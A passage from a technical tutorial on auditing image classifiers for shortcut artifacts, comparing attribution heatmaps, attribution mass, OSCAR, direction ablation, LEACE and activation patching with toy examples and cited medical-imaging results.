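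Results on single images are less clear. In a test with cats and dogs, two networks were trained on data in which fur colour indicated the species, and a third was trained on ordinary data. As the fur of one light-coloured dog was darkened, the biased networks scored 0.0109 and 0.0110 and the ordinary one 0.0099, though only the biased networks changed their predictions. Averaged over all the light-coloured dogs, the scores were 0.0034 and 0.0030 for the biased networks and 0.0009 for the ordinary one. Every result passed the significance test, including a score of 0.00006 for darkening the background, so the test did not help distinguish the networks.

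The measure also depends on the quality of the edits. When Penzel and Denzler asked the editing model to change only the background, it sometimes changed the fur instead, and once it replaced the animal, so they recommend that a person inspect the images. Timestamps add another problem because real pictures either have one or do not. The intermediate images would show a half-transparent timestamp, which did not appear in the classifier's training data, and a steep slope there may not matter for any picture a clinic would take.

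## The share of attribution that falls on the artifact

An auditor can also test whether a classifier relies on an artifact by looking at the image's pixels. An attribution method divides the classifier's output for one image among the pixels, giving each a relevance score. The map of these scores is a heatmap. Attribution mass is the share of total relevance that falls on the artifact. If a network relies on a printed date, for example, much of the relevance should lie on the date. The value depends heavily on the attribution method, because there are many reasonable ways to divide a nonlinear function's output among its inputs.

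### How a heatmap divides the output

Write xᵢ for one number in the image, such as the red value of one pixel, and Rᵢ for its relevance. The simplest method, gradient times input, runs the network forwards and backwards once and multiplies:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For a linear classifier f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ this is exact, since each number contributes wᵢxᵢ. For a neural network, the method assumes that the slope at the image stays the same all the way down to zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that it therefore compares every image with an all-zero reference, whether or not that suits the problem. They also describe how an input whose effect has saturated has a slope of 0 and gets no relevance, while an input just past a threshold gets too much. For example, if a unit outputs max(0, x − 10) and x is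 slightly above 10, the method gives x a relevance slightly above 10, although the output is only slightly above 0.

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point by an average along a path. The user picks a baseline image x′, often a black one, and blends it into the real image in 20 to 300 steps. The method computes the gradient at every step, averages the gradients and multiplies by the difference between image and baseline:

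Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and proved that the relevances add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. They also proved that the straight line is the only path for integrating the gradient that always gives equal relevance to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the result still depends on assumptions. The user also has to choose the baseline.

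Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and works backwards, one layer at a time. Suppose neuron j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ from the neurons i below it and has received relevance Rⱼ. It passes this relevance down in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ,

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. This is the ε-rule. The α1β0-rule counts only positive contributions:

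Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / (Σₖ (zₖwₖⱼ)⁺ + bⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ,

where the plus sign replaces negative numbers by 0. Relevance passes unchanged through a ReLU, the operation max(0, z) that follows most layers. The procedure ends at the pixels.

The two rules can give very different heatmaps. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the ε-rule is equivalent to gradient times input when ReLUs are the network's only nonlinearities, so it has the same problem with saturation. Other rules pass on a weighted amount of negative relevance. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that one of these worked well on CaffeNet, while the α1β0-rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

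### Attribution mass and the area of the mask

To compute attribution mass, the auditor needs a mask that marks the artifact's pixels. The formula is

M = Σ_(p in mask) R_p / Σ_(all p) R_p,

where R_p is the relevance of pixel p. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed this ratio to test attribution methods, using masks of the object that a network ought to look at. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* applies it to artifacts, with LRP as the attribution method, and reports it next to delta-TCAV for corrected classifiers.

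The share M is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image the mask covers. If relevance were spread evenly, a timestamp covering 2% of the image would have M = 0.02, so M = 0.10 is five times the expected value. For a ruler covering 10% of the image, M = 0.10 shows no concentration. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) makes this comparison by dividing positive relevance per pixel outside a box by positive relevance per pixel inside it. For the timestamp with M = 0.10, the ratio is (0.90/0.98) / (0.10/0.02) ≈ 0.18, so an average pixel on the timestamp receives more than five times as much relevance as one elsewhere.

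The same share of attribution can mean different things because mask sizes vary widely. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) uses three image collections in which the average mask covers 29.7% of the image for pets, 18.1% for infected lung tissue and 1.4% for air outside a collapsed lung. An attribution share of 0.30 would be about equal to the fraction of the image covered by the average pet mask, but over twenty times the fraction covered by the average collapsed-lung mask.

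An even spread is still a crude baseline. Skin photographs usually have the lesion in the middle, so a classifier that ignores timestamps will put far less than 2% of its relevance in a corner that covers 2% of the picture. The same corner's share in pictures without a timestamp is a better baseline, and measuring it takes only a few more heatmaps.

### Positive, signed or absolute relevance

Relevance is negative when a pixel lowers the class score, and the formula for M has no rule for handling this. For example, if a head computes a1 + 3 − a2, the timestamp counts against melanoma. On an image with a1 = 2 and a2 = 3, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the lesion a relevance of 2 and the timestamp −3. The timestamp's share of the positive relevance is 0, and its share of the absolute relevance is 3/5 = 0.6. Its share of the signed relevance would be −3/−1 = 3, but a share can't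 exceed 1. Signed sums are therefore safe only if nearly all relevance has the same sign.

Taking absolute values detects the timestamp here but hides whether it supports or opposes the class. Counting only positive relevance shows support for the class but misses every artifact that is evidence against it. Cedro and Chlebus criticise measures that use only the magnitude, and propose one that counts positive relevance inside the mask and negative relevance outside it. An auditor can do something similar for an artifact by reporting its shares of the positive and negative relevance separately.

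In a colour image, every pixel has three relevances, and the auditor also has to choose how to combine them. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways and found that sums of squares gave the highest shares on the correct object. However, squaring gives large values more weight. If the timestamp has a relevance of 4 and the lesion 2, squaring raises the timestamp's share from 4/6 = 0.67 to 16/20 = 0.80.

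### The shares in the two-number classifier

The same methods work on the activations of the two-number classifier, with a1 and a2 in place of pixels. For an image with the timestamp, a1 = 2 and a2 = 3. Under Head A the gradient is (1, 2), so gradient times activation attributes 2 to the lesion and 6 to the timestamp, which gives the timestamp a share of 0.75. The attributions add up to 8, although the output is only 6, because the method applies the slope of 2 all the way down to a2 = 0, including a stretch where Head A is flat.

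Integrated gradients from zero follows the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3). Along this line a2 rises from 0 to 3, and the average slope over that range is 1.33 for both Head A and Head B, as computed earlier. The timestamp's relevance is therefore 3 × 1.33 = 4 under both heads, which equals its insertion effect. Its share of the attribution is 4/6.

| Head | Insertion effect | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients from zero | LRP, α1β0-rule |
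|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 or 0 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

All three methods distinguish Head A from Head C, which the TCAV score could not do. For Head B, the timestamp is either the main influence on the output or no influence at all, depending only on which attribution method is used.

LRP's attribution for Head B depends on which of two ways the head is built. One version computes a1 + 4·max(0, a2 − 1) − 4·max(0, a2 − 2), and the α1β0-rule gives the timestamp 80% of the relevance. The other computes a1 + 4 − 4·max(0, 1 − max(0, a2 − 1)), which is the same function. In this version the last ReLU outputs 0 at a2 = 3, the constant 4 absorbs the relevance, and the timestamp gets none. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because two networks with identical outputs can receive different attributions. Integrated gradients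 depends only on the function, so it gives both versions the same attribution.

The share depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the same image without the timestamp, (2, 0), only a2 changes along the path, so by completeness a2 receives the whole difference in output. Its relevance equals the insertion effect for each of the three heads (4, 4 and 0.03), but its share is always 1, even for Head C, so only the raw relevance is informative with this baseline.

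The choice matters as much in real networks. Arras and colleagues trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, such as what material the small cyan sphere has. On questions the network answered correctly, the average share of relevance that fell on the object in question was 0.43 for gradient times input, 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.85 for LRP. Integrated gradients reached 0.71 with a grey baseline, the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. The scenes have a grey background, which can collect relevance when the baseline is black but collects almost none when the baseline is grey.

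The researchers chose each method's settings and its way of combining colours to maximise the share, so these are the best results each method can produce. They cannot be certain that the network used only the object in question, but they checked questions about colour separately, because an object's colour is visible only on the object. On these questions, the scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02, so most of the variation comes from the attribution methods. An auditor who can choose the method after seeing the results can report a small share or a large one for the same classifier.

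### Artifacts without a region

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* trained a network on chest X-rays in which some of the images with an enlarged heart were artificially brightened. The paper reports no attribution mass for this artifact because the mask would cover the whole image and the share would always be 1. RRR does not suit the artifact for the same reason. Colour shifts from different scanners have the same problem. Measures that use an artifact direction avoid this problem, and the paper computes delta-TCAV for the brightness artifact.

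Even when an artifact has a clear outline, the relevance may not cover its whole mask. The paper also inserted a black surround, like the view through a microscope, into pictures of melanoma, and found that the networks responded mostly to the edge of the circle. Attribution mass still counts this relevance if the mask includes the edge. But the large black area adds to the mask's size, so the relevance looks low relative to the mask's area.

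Artifacts can also cover image regions that matter for the classification. If a ruler or a hair crosses the lesion, relevance inside the mask may belong to the lesion underneath, and the share cannot separate the lesion's relevance from the artifact's.

### Why a share can fall without a change in use

An artifact's share of attribution depends on how much attribution the rest of the image receives. Suppose further training multiplies Head A's weight on the lesion by five, so that it computes 5·a1 + 2·max(0, a2 − 1). Integrated gradients from zero now gives the lesion 10 and the timestamp 4, and the timestamp's share falls from 0.67 to 0.29. Printing the timestamp still adds 4 to the output, so the classifier responds to it as strongly as before, although it may now influence the diagnosis less because lesions differ more in their scores.

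The share can also stay the same when the insertion effect changes. If Head A's whole output shrinks to a tenth of its size, the insertion effect drops from 4 to 0.4, but the share stays at 0.67. Reporting the total relevance on the mask next to the share would reveal both changes.

The share also depends on the image. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the share that plain gradients gave the correct object for the same network averaged 0.49 over all correctly answered questions and 0.82 when the object was large. An auditor should therefore compare shares on the same images before and after a correction.

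### Evidence from an absent artifact

A classifier can also use the absence of an artifact. If every harmless mole in the training data has a colourful patch next to it, a picture without a patch is probably a melanoma. The head a1 + 3 − a2 behaves this way. When a1 is 2, it outputs 5 without the timestamp and 2 with it. Without the timestamp, a2 is 0, so gradient times activation and integrated gradients from zero both give a2 a relevance of 0. The heatmap therefore doesn't show that the missing timestamp raised the melanoma output by 3.

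*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows this first in a network small enough to inspect. The network has one output for images with a green pixel and another for images without one. The second output has a negative weight on green, but its heatmap for an image without green marks only the red and blue pixels.

Their skin-lesion experiment uses a subset of ISIC 2020 with equal numbers of harmless and malignant lesions, split into 1,168 training images and 524 test images. They put a colourful patch into every harmless training image and into no malignant one. Then they trained a variant of ResNet-50 in three ways, with five runs each. The first had no correction. The second penalised the relevance, measured by integrated gradients, of patch pixels for the image's true class, which was always "harmless" because only harmless lesions had patches. The third penalised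 the relevance of patch pixels for both "harmless" and "malignant".

| Penalty during training | Relevance on patch, harmless images | Relevance on patch, malignant images | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy on malignant images with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| True class only | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Both classes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.43 |

With the penalty on the true class, the patch's share of the relevance in the heatmaps drops from 0.40 to 0.08 on harmless images with patches, the combination found in the training data. But the network recognises only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch, compared with 88% of those without one. It still uses the patch as evidence against "malignant", though no longer as evidence for "harmless". Adding the penalty for the other class changes the share on harmless images by only 0.01 but raises accuracy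 on malignant images with patches to 43%.

The corrected network in Hesse and colleagues' study still depends heavily on the patch, because it drops from 88% to 43% on malignant lesions when a patch appears. They conclude that their correction successfully removes the bias, since accuracy without patches reaches 0.81, the same as for a network trained on data without patches. But accuracy on clean images is a poor measure of dependence on the patch. When only half of the training images followed the patch rule, all three versions scored 0.82 or 0.83 on clean images, and 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64 when the patches were on malignant lesions instead of harmless ones.

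Their remedy for heatmaps is to compute the relevance for a class on images of other classes. For example, if the absence of a patch counts as evidence for "malignant", a heatmap for that output on a harmless lesion with a patch gives the patch negative relevance. In the two-number classifier, the head a1 + 3 − a2 gives the timestamp a relevance of −3 on images that have one. This works only if the auditor keeps the sign, because the artifact's share of positive relevance would still be 0.

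Negative relevance can also be noise, so Hesse and colleagues checked the interpretation by inserting the patch into a malignant image. Strong negative relevance then appeared on the patch. The extra heatmaps roughly doubled the computation needed for training in this experiment, and they require more computation as the number of classes grows. Attribution on other classes also requires images that contain the artifact, which an auditor may not have if nobody suspects the artifact.

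### Comparing region rankings across models

The share for a single classifier is hard to interpret because we don't know what it would be in a classifier that ignored the artifact. OSCAR, introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), provides a reference point by training two more networks. One is trained for the same task on balanced data, and the other is trained to detect the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR compares the audited classifier with both and does not need a mask of the artifact.

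For each test image, OSCAR makes a heatmap from each of the three networks and divides it into regions, which may be grid squares or parts of an anatomical atlas. It averages the relevance within each region and ranks the regions from most to least important. The median rank of each region over all test images gives one ranking per network. OSCAR then uses a partial correlation to measure how much the audited network's ranking agrees with the detector's beyond what the reference network's ranking explains. It predicts the audited network's ranks and the detector's ranks separately from the reference network's ranks by linear regression, then correlates the two sets of errors.

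Achara and colleagues test the correlation for significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled correlation is as extreme as the real one. They also resample the test images 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

One test audited a network trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Its 10,000 training images included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. Another test audited a network trained to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays, with a similar imbalance between the sexes. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces and 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays. As the training images included more of the rare combinations of sex and label, the correlations fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays. A linear probe would have missed this change, because it recovered sex from a ResNet-50's features almost as well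 in the balanced face network (AUROC 0.972) as in the most biased one (0.982).

Achara and colleagues also intervened on the regions that OSCAR identified. Without retraining, they weakened the regions that the audited network shared with the sex detector and strengthened those it shared with the reference network. For the ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of sex and hair colour rose from 21% to 75%. When they moved the weights to the wrong places, it stayed at 21% on average. On X-rays, accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% for one network and fell slightly for the other. The ranking found regions that mattered for faces, but the evidence for X-rays is weak, possibly because the cues to a patient's sex are spread over most of the image.

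The correlation, like the TCAV score, does not depend on magnitude, so two networks that differ only slightly from the reference network can still have a high correlation. The shuffling test treats regions as interchangeable, but neighbouring regions in these heatmaps are closely related. Most of the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. In a ResNet-50, that layer has 7 × 7 positions for pictures of this size, and stretching those 49 values over 196 or 784 grid squares makes the p-values too small.

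OSCAR also requires roughly aligned images, so that a region shows the same part of the face or body in each one. Photographs of skin lesions rarely meet this condition. Because OSCAR takes the median over all test images, a timestamp in 1% of them would not show up in the ranking unless the auditor ran the comparison on the timestamped images alone.

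## Ablating or patching the artifact direction

Ablation and patching change the layer's activations and rerun the head, so they measure a real change in the output, as the insertion effect does. Derivatives and heatmaps describe an output the network has already computed. Ablation also works on photographs that can't be edited, because it needs only the activations and h. But it removes everything along h, and an estimated h usually contains more than the artifact.

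### Removing the component along h

With h scaled to length 1, the component of the activations along h is the number h·a. Subtracting it gives

a′ = a − (h·a)h,

which is zero along h and unchanged at right angles to it. The auditor can also put some other number c in its place:

a′ = a − (h·a)h + c·h.

The ablation effect is g(a′) − g(a). In the two-number classifier, h is (0, 1) and clean images have a2 = 0, so setting c = 0 moves a2 from 3 to 0 on a timestamped image. The output falls by 4 under Heads A and B and by 0.03 under Head C. These are the insertion effects with their signs reversed. Head B's output falls even though its derivative is 0 at a2 = 3, because ablation moves a2 across the whole range in which the output depends on it.

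Choosing c = 0 works here only because clean images have a2 = 0. Suppose a2 is 5 on clean images and 8 on timestamped ones, and the head computes a1 + a2. The timestamp then adds 3 to the output. Setting a2 to 0 lowers the output by 8 on timestamped images and by 5 on clean images, which had no timestamp to remove. Setting a2 to its clean mean, 5, lowers the output by 3 on timestamped images and leaves it unchanged on clean ones. This is the P-ClArC formula.

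An auditor who doesn't know which images are clean might use the mean of a2 over all images. If half of the images carry the timestamp, that mean is 1.5, a value no real image has. The table shows how each choice changes the output when a1 = 2.

| Head | Timestamped image, a2 set to 0 | Clean image, a2 set to 0 | Timestamped image, a2 set to 1.5 | Clean image, a2 set to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
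| A | −4 | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| B | −4 | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| C | −0.03 | 0 | −0.015 | +0.015 |

Head A and Head B depend on the timestamp equally, but when c is the overall mean, the results on timestamped images suggest that Head A depends on it more. The choice of c matters less when the artifact is rare. If 1% of the images carry the timestamp, the overall mean is 0.03 and the results are nearly the same as with the clean mean.

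Ablation removes only what is present, so an auditor with no timestamped images will find no effect under Head A, even though printing a timestamp would add 4. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a similar gap in small artificial networks. Bal trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Some of these directions matched a feature almost perfectly but were never active when the feature was present. Ablating them had exactly zero effect, but pushing the activations along them still changed the output.

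### Controls and reporting

Removing any direction changes the head's output a little, so an ablation effect needs a comparison. The usual control ablates random directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT. In a layer with m activations, a random unit vector captures on average 1/m of the squared length of any fixed vector, or about 0.2% when m is 512. Ablating a random direction therefore hardly moves the activations, and ablating h can have a larger effect simply because images differ a lot along h. A fairer control moves each image's activations in a random direction by the same distance that ablating h moved them.

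Ablating h on clean images can show whether h contains some of the melanoma signal, which neither control can show. If c is the clean mean and h contains only the artifact, ablation should barely change the outputs on clean images. A large change means that ablation has damaged something other than the artifact signal.

The auditor can report the effect as a change in logits, a change in accuracy, or the share of images whose predicted class changes (flips). These measures can differ a lot. Suppose the classifier predicts melanoma when its output is above 4. Under Head A, ablation lowers the output for a timestamped lesion with a1 = 2 from 6 to 2, which flips the prediction. The output for a timestamped lesion with a1 = 10 also falls by 4 but stays above the threshold, so the prediction doesn't change.

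Accuracy can stay the same even when ablation flips predictions. Suppose a set of timestamped lesions all have a1 = 2, and half are melanomas and half are harmless. Head A classifies them all as melanoma before ablation and all as harmless afterward, so every prediction changes but accuracy stays at 50%. Computing accuracy separately for each class shows the change, with accuracy falling from 100% to 0% on melanomas and rising from 0% to 100% on harmless lesions.

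Logit changes of opposite sign can cancel when averaged, as the derivatives did for the head a1 + 5(a1 − 2)·a2, so the auditor should also report the average absolute change.

### AblGap

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, summarise ablation by group in one number. They take an attribute's pattern CAV, the difference of the two group means, and set the component along it to zero. For a group g of images, they record the drop in accuracy,

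ΔAcc_g = Acc_g(a) − Acc_g(a′).

With R for the images that have the attribute and U for those that do not, the ablation gap is

AblGap = |ΔAcc_R − ΔAcc_U|.

Subtracting the accuracy drop on U discounts damage that affects both groups equally. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so if accuracy on U stays the same, AblGap is 20 points whether ablation lowers or raises accuracy on R by 20 points. Deng and colleagues tentatively describe the drop as exploitation, where the component helped the classifier on R, and the rise as interference, where it hurt. They warn that the unsigned gap cannot distinguish between the two, and that even the signed drop does not isolate the attribute's causal role, because the direction can contain class information.

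The sign also depends on the labels of the images in the group. Suppose every lesion has a1 = 2 and every timestamped lesion is a melanoma. Ablating the timestamp under Head A lowers accuracy on R from 100% to 0%, which looks like exploitation. If every timestamped lesion is instead harmless, the same ablation raises accuracy from 0% to 100%, which looks like interference. In both cases, AblGap is 100 points and the head uses the timestamp in the same way.

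The largest gap that Deng and colleagues discuss for face photographs is 55.5 points. It came from a network trained to detect blond hair, with the person's sex as the attribute. The network's training method gave extra weight to images an earlier network had misclassified. Because the published plot shows only unsigned gaps, they conclude only that ablation affected the two groups very differently.

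In a more controlled experiment, Deng and colleagues printed a watermark on half of the ImageNet training images, then trained one network normally and another with a penalty on the distance between the mean activations of watermarked and unmarked images of the same class. With the penalty, AblGap fell from 16.1 points to 0.1 and accuracy on watermarked test images rose from 52.6% to 75.6%, while clean accuracy stayed at 76.0%. AblGap and accuracy agree here, but the fall in AblGap is weaker evidence than the rise in accuracy because the penalty shrinks the same kind of mean difference that defines the ablated direction. Deng and colleagues also recompute the direction for every network, so a difference in AblGap between two networks partly reflects a difference in the ablated direction.

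### Erasing a whole subspace

A classifier can encode an artifact along several directions. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, extend P-ClArC to several artifacts, and their formula works equally well for several directions of one artifact. If the columns of a matrix V are the directions, it sets all of their components to the clean mean at once:

a′ = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z),

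where z is the mean activation of clean images. The middle factor corrects for directions that are not at right angles to each other. Without it, the formula would subtract the part they share more than once.

Iterative null-space projection (INLP), the procedure behind amnesic probing, finds the directions as it goes. Step k removes the component along w_k, the weights of the newest probe scaled to length 1:

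a⁽ᵏ⁾ = a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ − (w_k·a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)w_k.

The directions it removes are probe weights, which are filter CAVs, rather than the directions in which the artifact moves the activations.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs no iteration. Let t be the artifact label, μ the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations and δ = cov[a, t]. For a label with two values, the formula is

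a′ = a − δ · (δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ)) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The vector δ points along the pattern CAV, and Σ⁻¹δ is a filter CAV, the weight vector of an unpenalised least-squares classifier. LEACE therefore measures the artifact with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. The covariance between a′ and t is zero, so no linear probe can predict t from a′ better than a constant guess. Among all linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations the least on average.

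The earlier example with activations (t + z, z), where t represents the timestamp and z an unrelated property such as skin tone, shows how much the methods differ. Suppose t and z are uncorrelated.

| Method | Direction or directions | Activations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the pattern CAV | (1, 0) | (constant, z) |
| INLP, first step | (1, −1) | (z + t/2, z + t/2) |
| INLP, second step | (1, −1) and (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
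| LEACE | measured with (1, −1), subtracted along (1, 0) | (z + constant, z) |

The first step of INLP adds the timestamp to an activation that did not contain it, and the second removes both the timestamp and the skin tone. Ablating the pattern CAV preserves skin tone in only one of the two activations, whereas LEACE preserves it in both. If timestamps occur only on melanomas, LEACE loses this advantage, because δ then includes the melanoma signal and erasing everything linearly related to t removes that signal too.

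### Damage to other features

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that INLP can damage features needed for the task even when the activations already separate into task features and concept features, and the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. Task features cannot improve the probe's accuracy in this case, but the probe still uses them if they agree with the concept label on the images closest to its boundary.

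A probe trained to detect the concept can also use the task feature, because doing so can increase the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest images. Support vector machines maximise the margin, and logistic regression approaches the maximum if trained for long enough. Suppose the nearest image with the concept has a concept feature of 1 and a task feature of 1, and the nearest one without it has −1 and −1. A probe that uses only the concept feature has a margin of 1, while one that weights both features equally has a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41, so training pushes the probe towards equal weights.

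Removing such a probe's direction mixes the two features. Let the unit weights be 0.6 on the task feature m and 0.8 on the concept feature p. After one projection, the task coordinate is

m − 0.6(0.6m + 0.8p) = 0.64m − 0.48p.

A head that used only m, and so ignored the concept, now depends on p. An image with m = 1 and p = 0 gets a task coordinate of 0.64, while one with m = 1 and p = 2 gets −0.32, so a head with its threshold at zero would classify them differently. Further projections cannot separate the features again, and enough of them can reduce the activations to zero.

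Kumar and colleagues found this damage in a synthetic task and three kinds of text data. The more closely the concept correlated with the task label, the more task information INLP removed, until the classifier was guessing. When they started from a classifier that did not use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy, whatever the correlation. They conclude that amnesic probing is flawed because it treats a drop in performance after a concept is removed as evidence that the model used the concept.

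In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) search text for surface patterns that correlate with a label, then separately test whether the classifier uses each pattern by editing it out of real examples and checking whether the output changes. This measures the insertion effect in reverse, on text. They tested eight patterns on a BERT model trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones in the IMDB dataset. Each pattern was a list of words such as "stupid" and "terrible". Removing the words while preserving the review's meaning changed the predicted probability by 0.67 percentage points on average, and none of the eight effects was significant.

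Ravuru and Srivastava then erased the eight patterns with LEACE anyway, which cut accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22% on IMDB and from 78.95% to 62.75% on short social media posts. An auditor who ran only LEACE would have concluded that the classifier depended heavily on those words. The researchers explain that LEACE erased the whole sentiment signal that the task requires, which is spread over many activations. The result comes from one network and one training run.

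LEACE can also improve performance. On a dataset of toxic comments, where edits had confirmed that BERT used the suspected patterns, LEACE raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 65.4%. But it lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, even though edits had confirmed nine of the ten suspected patterns. A large drop in accuracy after erasure therefore doesn't show whether the model used the erased direction.

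Bareeva and colleagues found collateral damage of this kind in image classifiers. P-ClArC assumes that clean images do not vary along h, but theirs did. In a ResNet-18 trained on ISIC 2019, the direction for light reflections was also active on clean images with pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. The direction's average cosine similarity to the true shift was only 0.62 even when they estimated it from pairs of images that differed only in the reflection, and 0.47 when they used ordinary images from the dataset.

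One remedy is to suppress an artifact only when the classifier predicts a class associated with it, when a detector finds it in the image, or when both are true. For example, a classifier may rely on hurdles to recognise horses, and the hurdle direction may overlap with the one for stripes. Suppressing the hurdle direction in every image would then make zebras harder to recognise, so the correction skips images classified as zebras.

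Suppressing three artifacts on every image lowered the ResNet-18's clean accuracy on ISIC 2019 from 83.3% to 61.0%, while conditional suppression kept it at 83.0% or higher. On FunnyBirds images with ten artifacts, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 3.6% under constant suppression but stayed between 92.6% and 93.3% under the conditional versions. However, conditional suppression fails to start when its condition is wrong. In a VGG16 tested on skin images that all had a reflection added, constant suppression raised accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, while suppression triggered by the detector raised it to only 27.6%.

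These results support reporting the ablation effect separately for clean and artifact images when the goal is to measure the network's use of the direction rather than to correct the network. Ablating the direction only in images that contain the artifact does not fully solve the problem because, as Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge, h can still contain other features in those images.

### Patching between paired images

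Patching takes the replacement value from another image. Suppose the auditor has a clean image x and a copy φ(x) with the timestamp, and write Δa for the difference between their activations. Patching from the copy into the clean image along a unit direction d gives

a′ = a + (d·Δa)d.

The component along d now has the value that the timestamp causes in this image. Everything orthogonal to d stays as it was in the clean image.

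Patching the whole layer instead of one direction gives a + Δa, the activation of the timestamped copy. The output therefore changes by exactly the insertion effect, provided that no connection skips the layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) calls this whole-state patching and uses it as the reference for patches along single directions. Because no direction is fitted, the result depends only on the network and the two inputs.

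The auditor can also patch in the opposite direction, from the clean image into the timestamped copy, and the two results may differ. Suppose a layer encodes the timestamp twice, in a2 and a3, which are both 0 without it and 3 with it, and the head computes

a1 + 2·max(0, max(a2, a3) − 1).

Patching the timestamped value of a2 into the clean image raises the output by 4. Patching the clean value of a2 into the timestamped image does not change the output, because a3 is still 3. An auditor who only removes a2 would therefore miss the timestamp's insertion effect of 4.

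These measurements depend on pairing images that differ only in the timestamp. Two photographs of different patients also differ in the lesion, the skin and the lighting, so the shift along d can include these differences. Whole-layer patching then swaps one image's output for the other's, so it no longer provides a reference for the timestamp's effect.

### The first-order effect of a patch

For a small change v in the activations, the output changes by approximately w·v, where w is the gradient ∇g. A patch along d makes the change v = (d·Δa)d, so its effect is approximately

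(w·d)(d·Δa).

The first factor is the directional derivative along d, and the second is how far the artifact moves the activations along d. TCAV uses only the first factor, and only its sign. For whole-state patching the change is v = Δa, so the effect is approximately

w·Δa.

Take a full set of unit directions d₁, …, d_m at right angles to each other. The parts of Δa along them add up to Δa, so

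Σᵢ (w·dᵢ)(dᵢ·Δa) = w·Δa.

The effects of the separate patches therefore add up to the effect of the whole patch. The effect of one direction can exceed that total only if the effects of the other directions add up to a negative number.

Two directions always reproduce the whole-state effect to first order. One is Δa itself scaled to length 1, and the other is the gradient scaled to length 1. Substituting either for d leaves w·Δa. Directions strictly between the two give more. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for one pair of inputs, the effect of a single direction can lie anywhere from

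½(w·Δa − ‖w‖‖Δa‖) to ½(w·Δa + ‖w‖‖Δa‖),

and that the direction halfway between w and Δa reaches the upper end. This matters for estimates of h. A direction that leans from the true shift towards the gradient has a larger patch effect than the true shift, although it represents the timestamp less accurately.

The formula is an approximation and can be inaccurate for a head with thresholds. In the two-number classifier, the timestamp shifts a2 by 3. Halfway between the clean and the timestamped image, at a2 = 1.5, Head A has a slope of 2 and Head B a slope of 4. The formula therefore gives first-order effects of 6 and 12, but rerunning the head gives 4 for both. The auditor should rerun the head to measure the effect and use the formula only to interpret the result.

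For a convolutional layer, the auditor patches along d at every position and sums these products over the grid to get the first-order effect.

### The patching illusion

For example, a head might compute 2·a1, where a1 measures the lesion, while a timestamp raises a2 by 3. The gradient is (2, 0) and the timestamp shifts the activations by (0, 3). Their dot product is 0, so the network ignores the timestamp. We then patch along d = (1, 1)/√2.

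| Patch | w·d | d·Δa | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion direction (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Timestamp direction (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 3 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 1.41 | −2.12 | −3 |
| Whole state | – | – | 0 |

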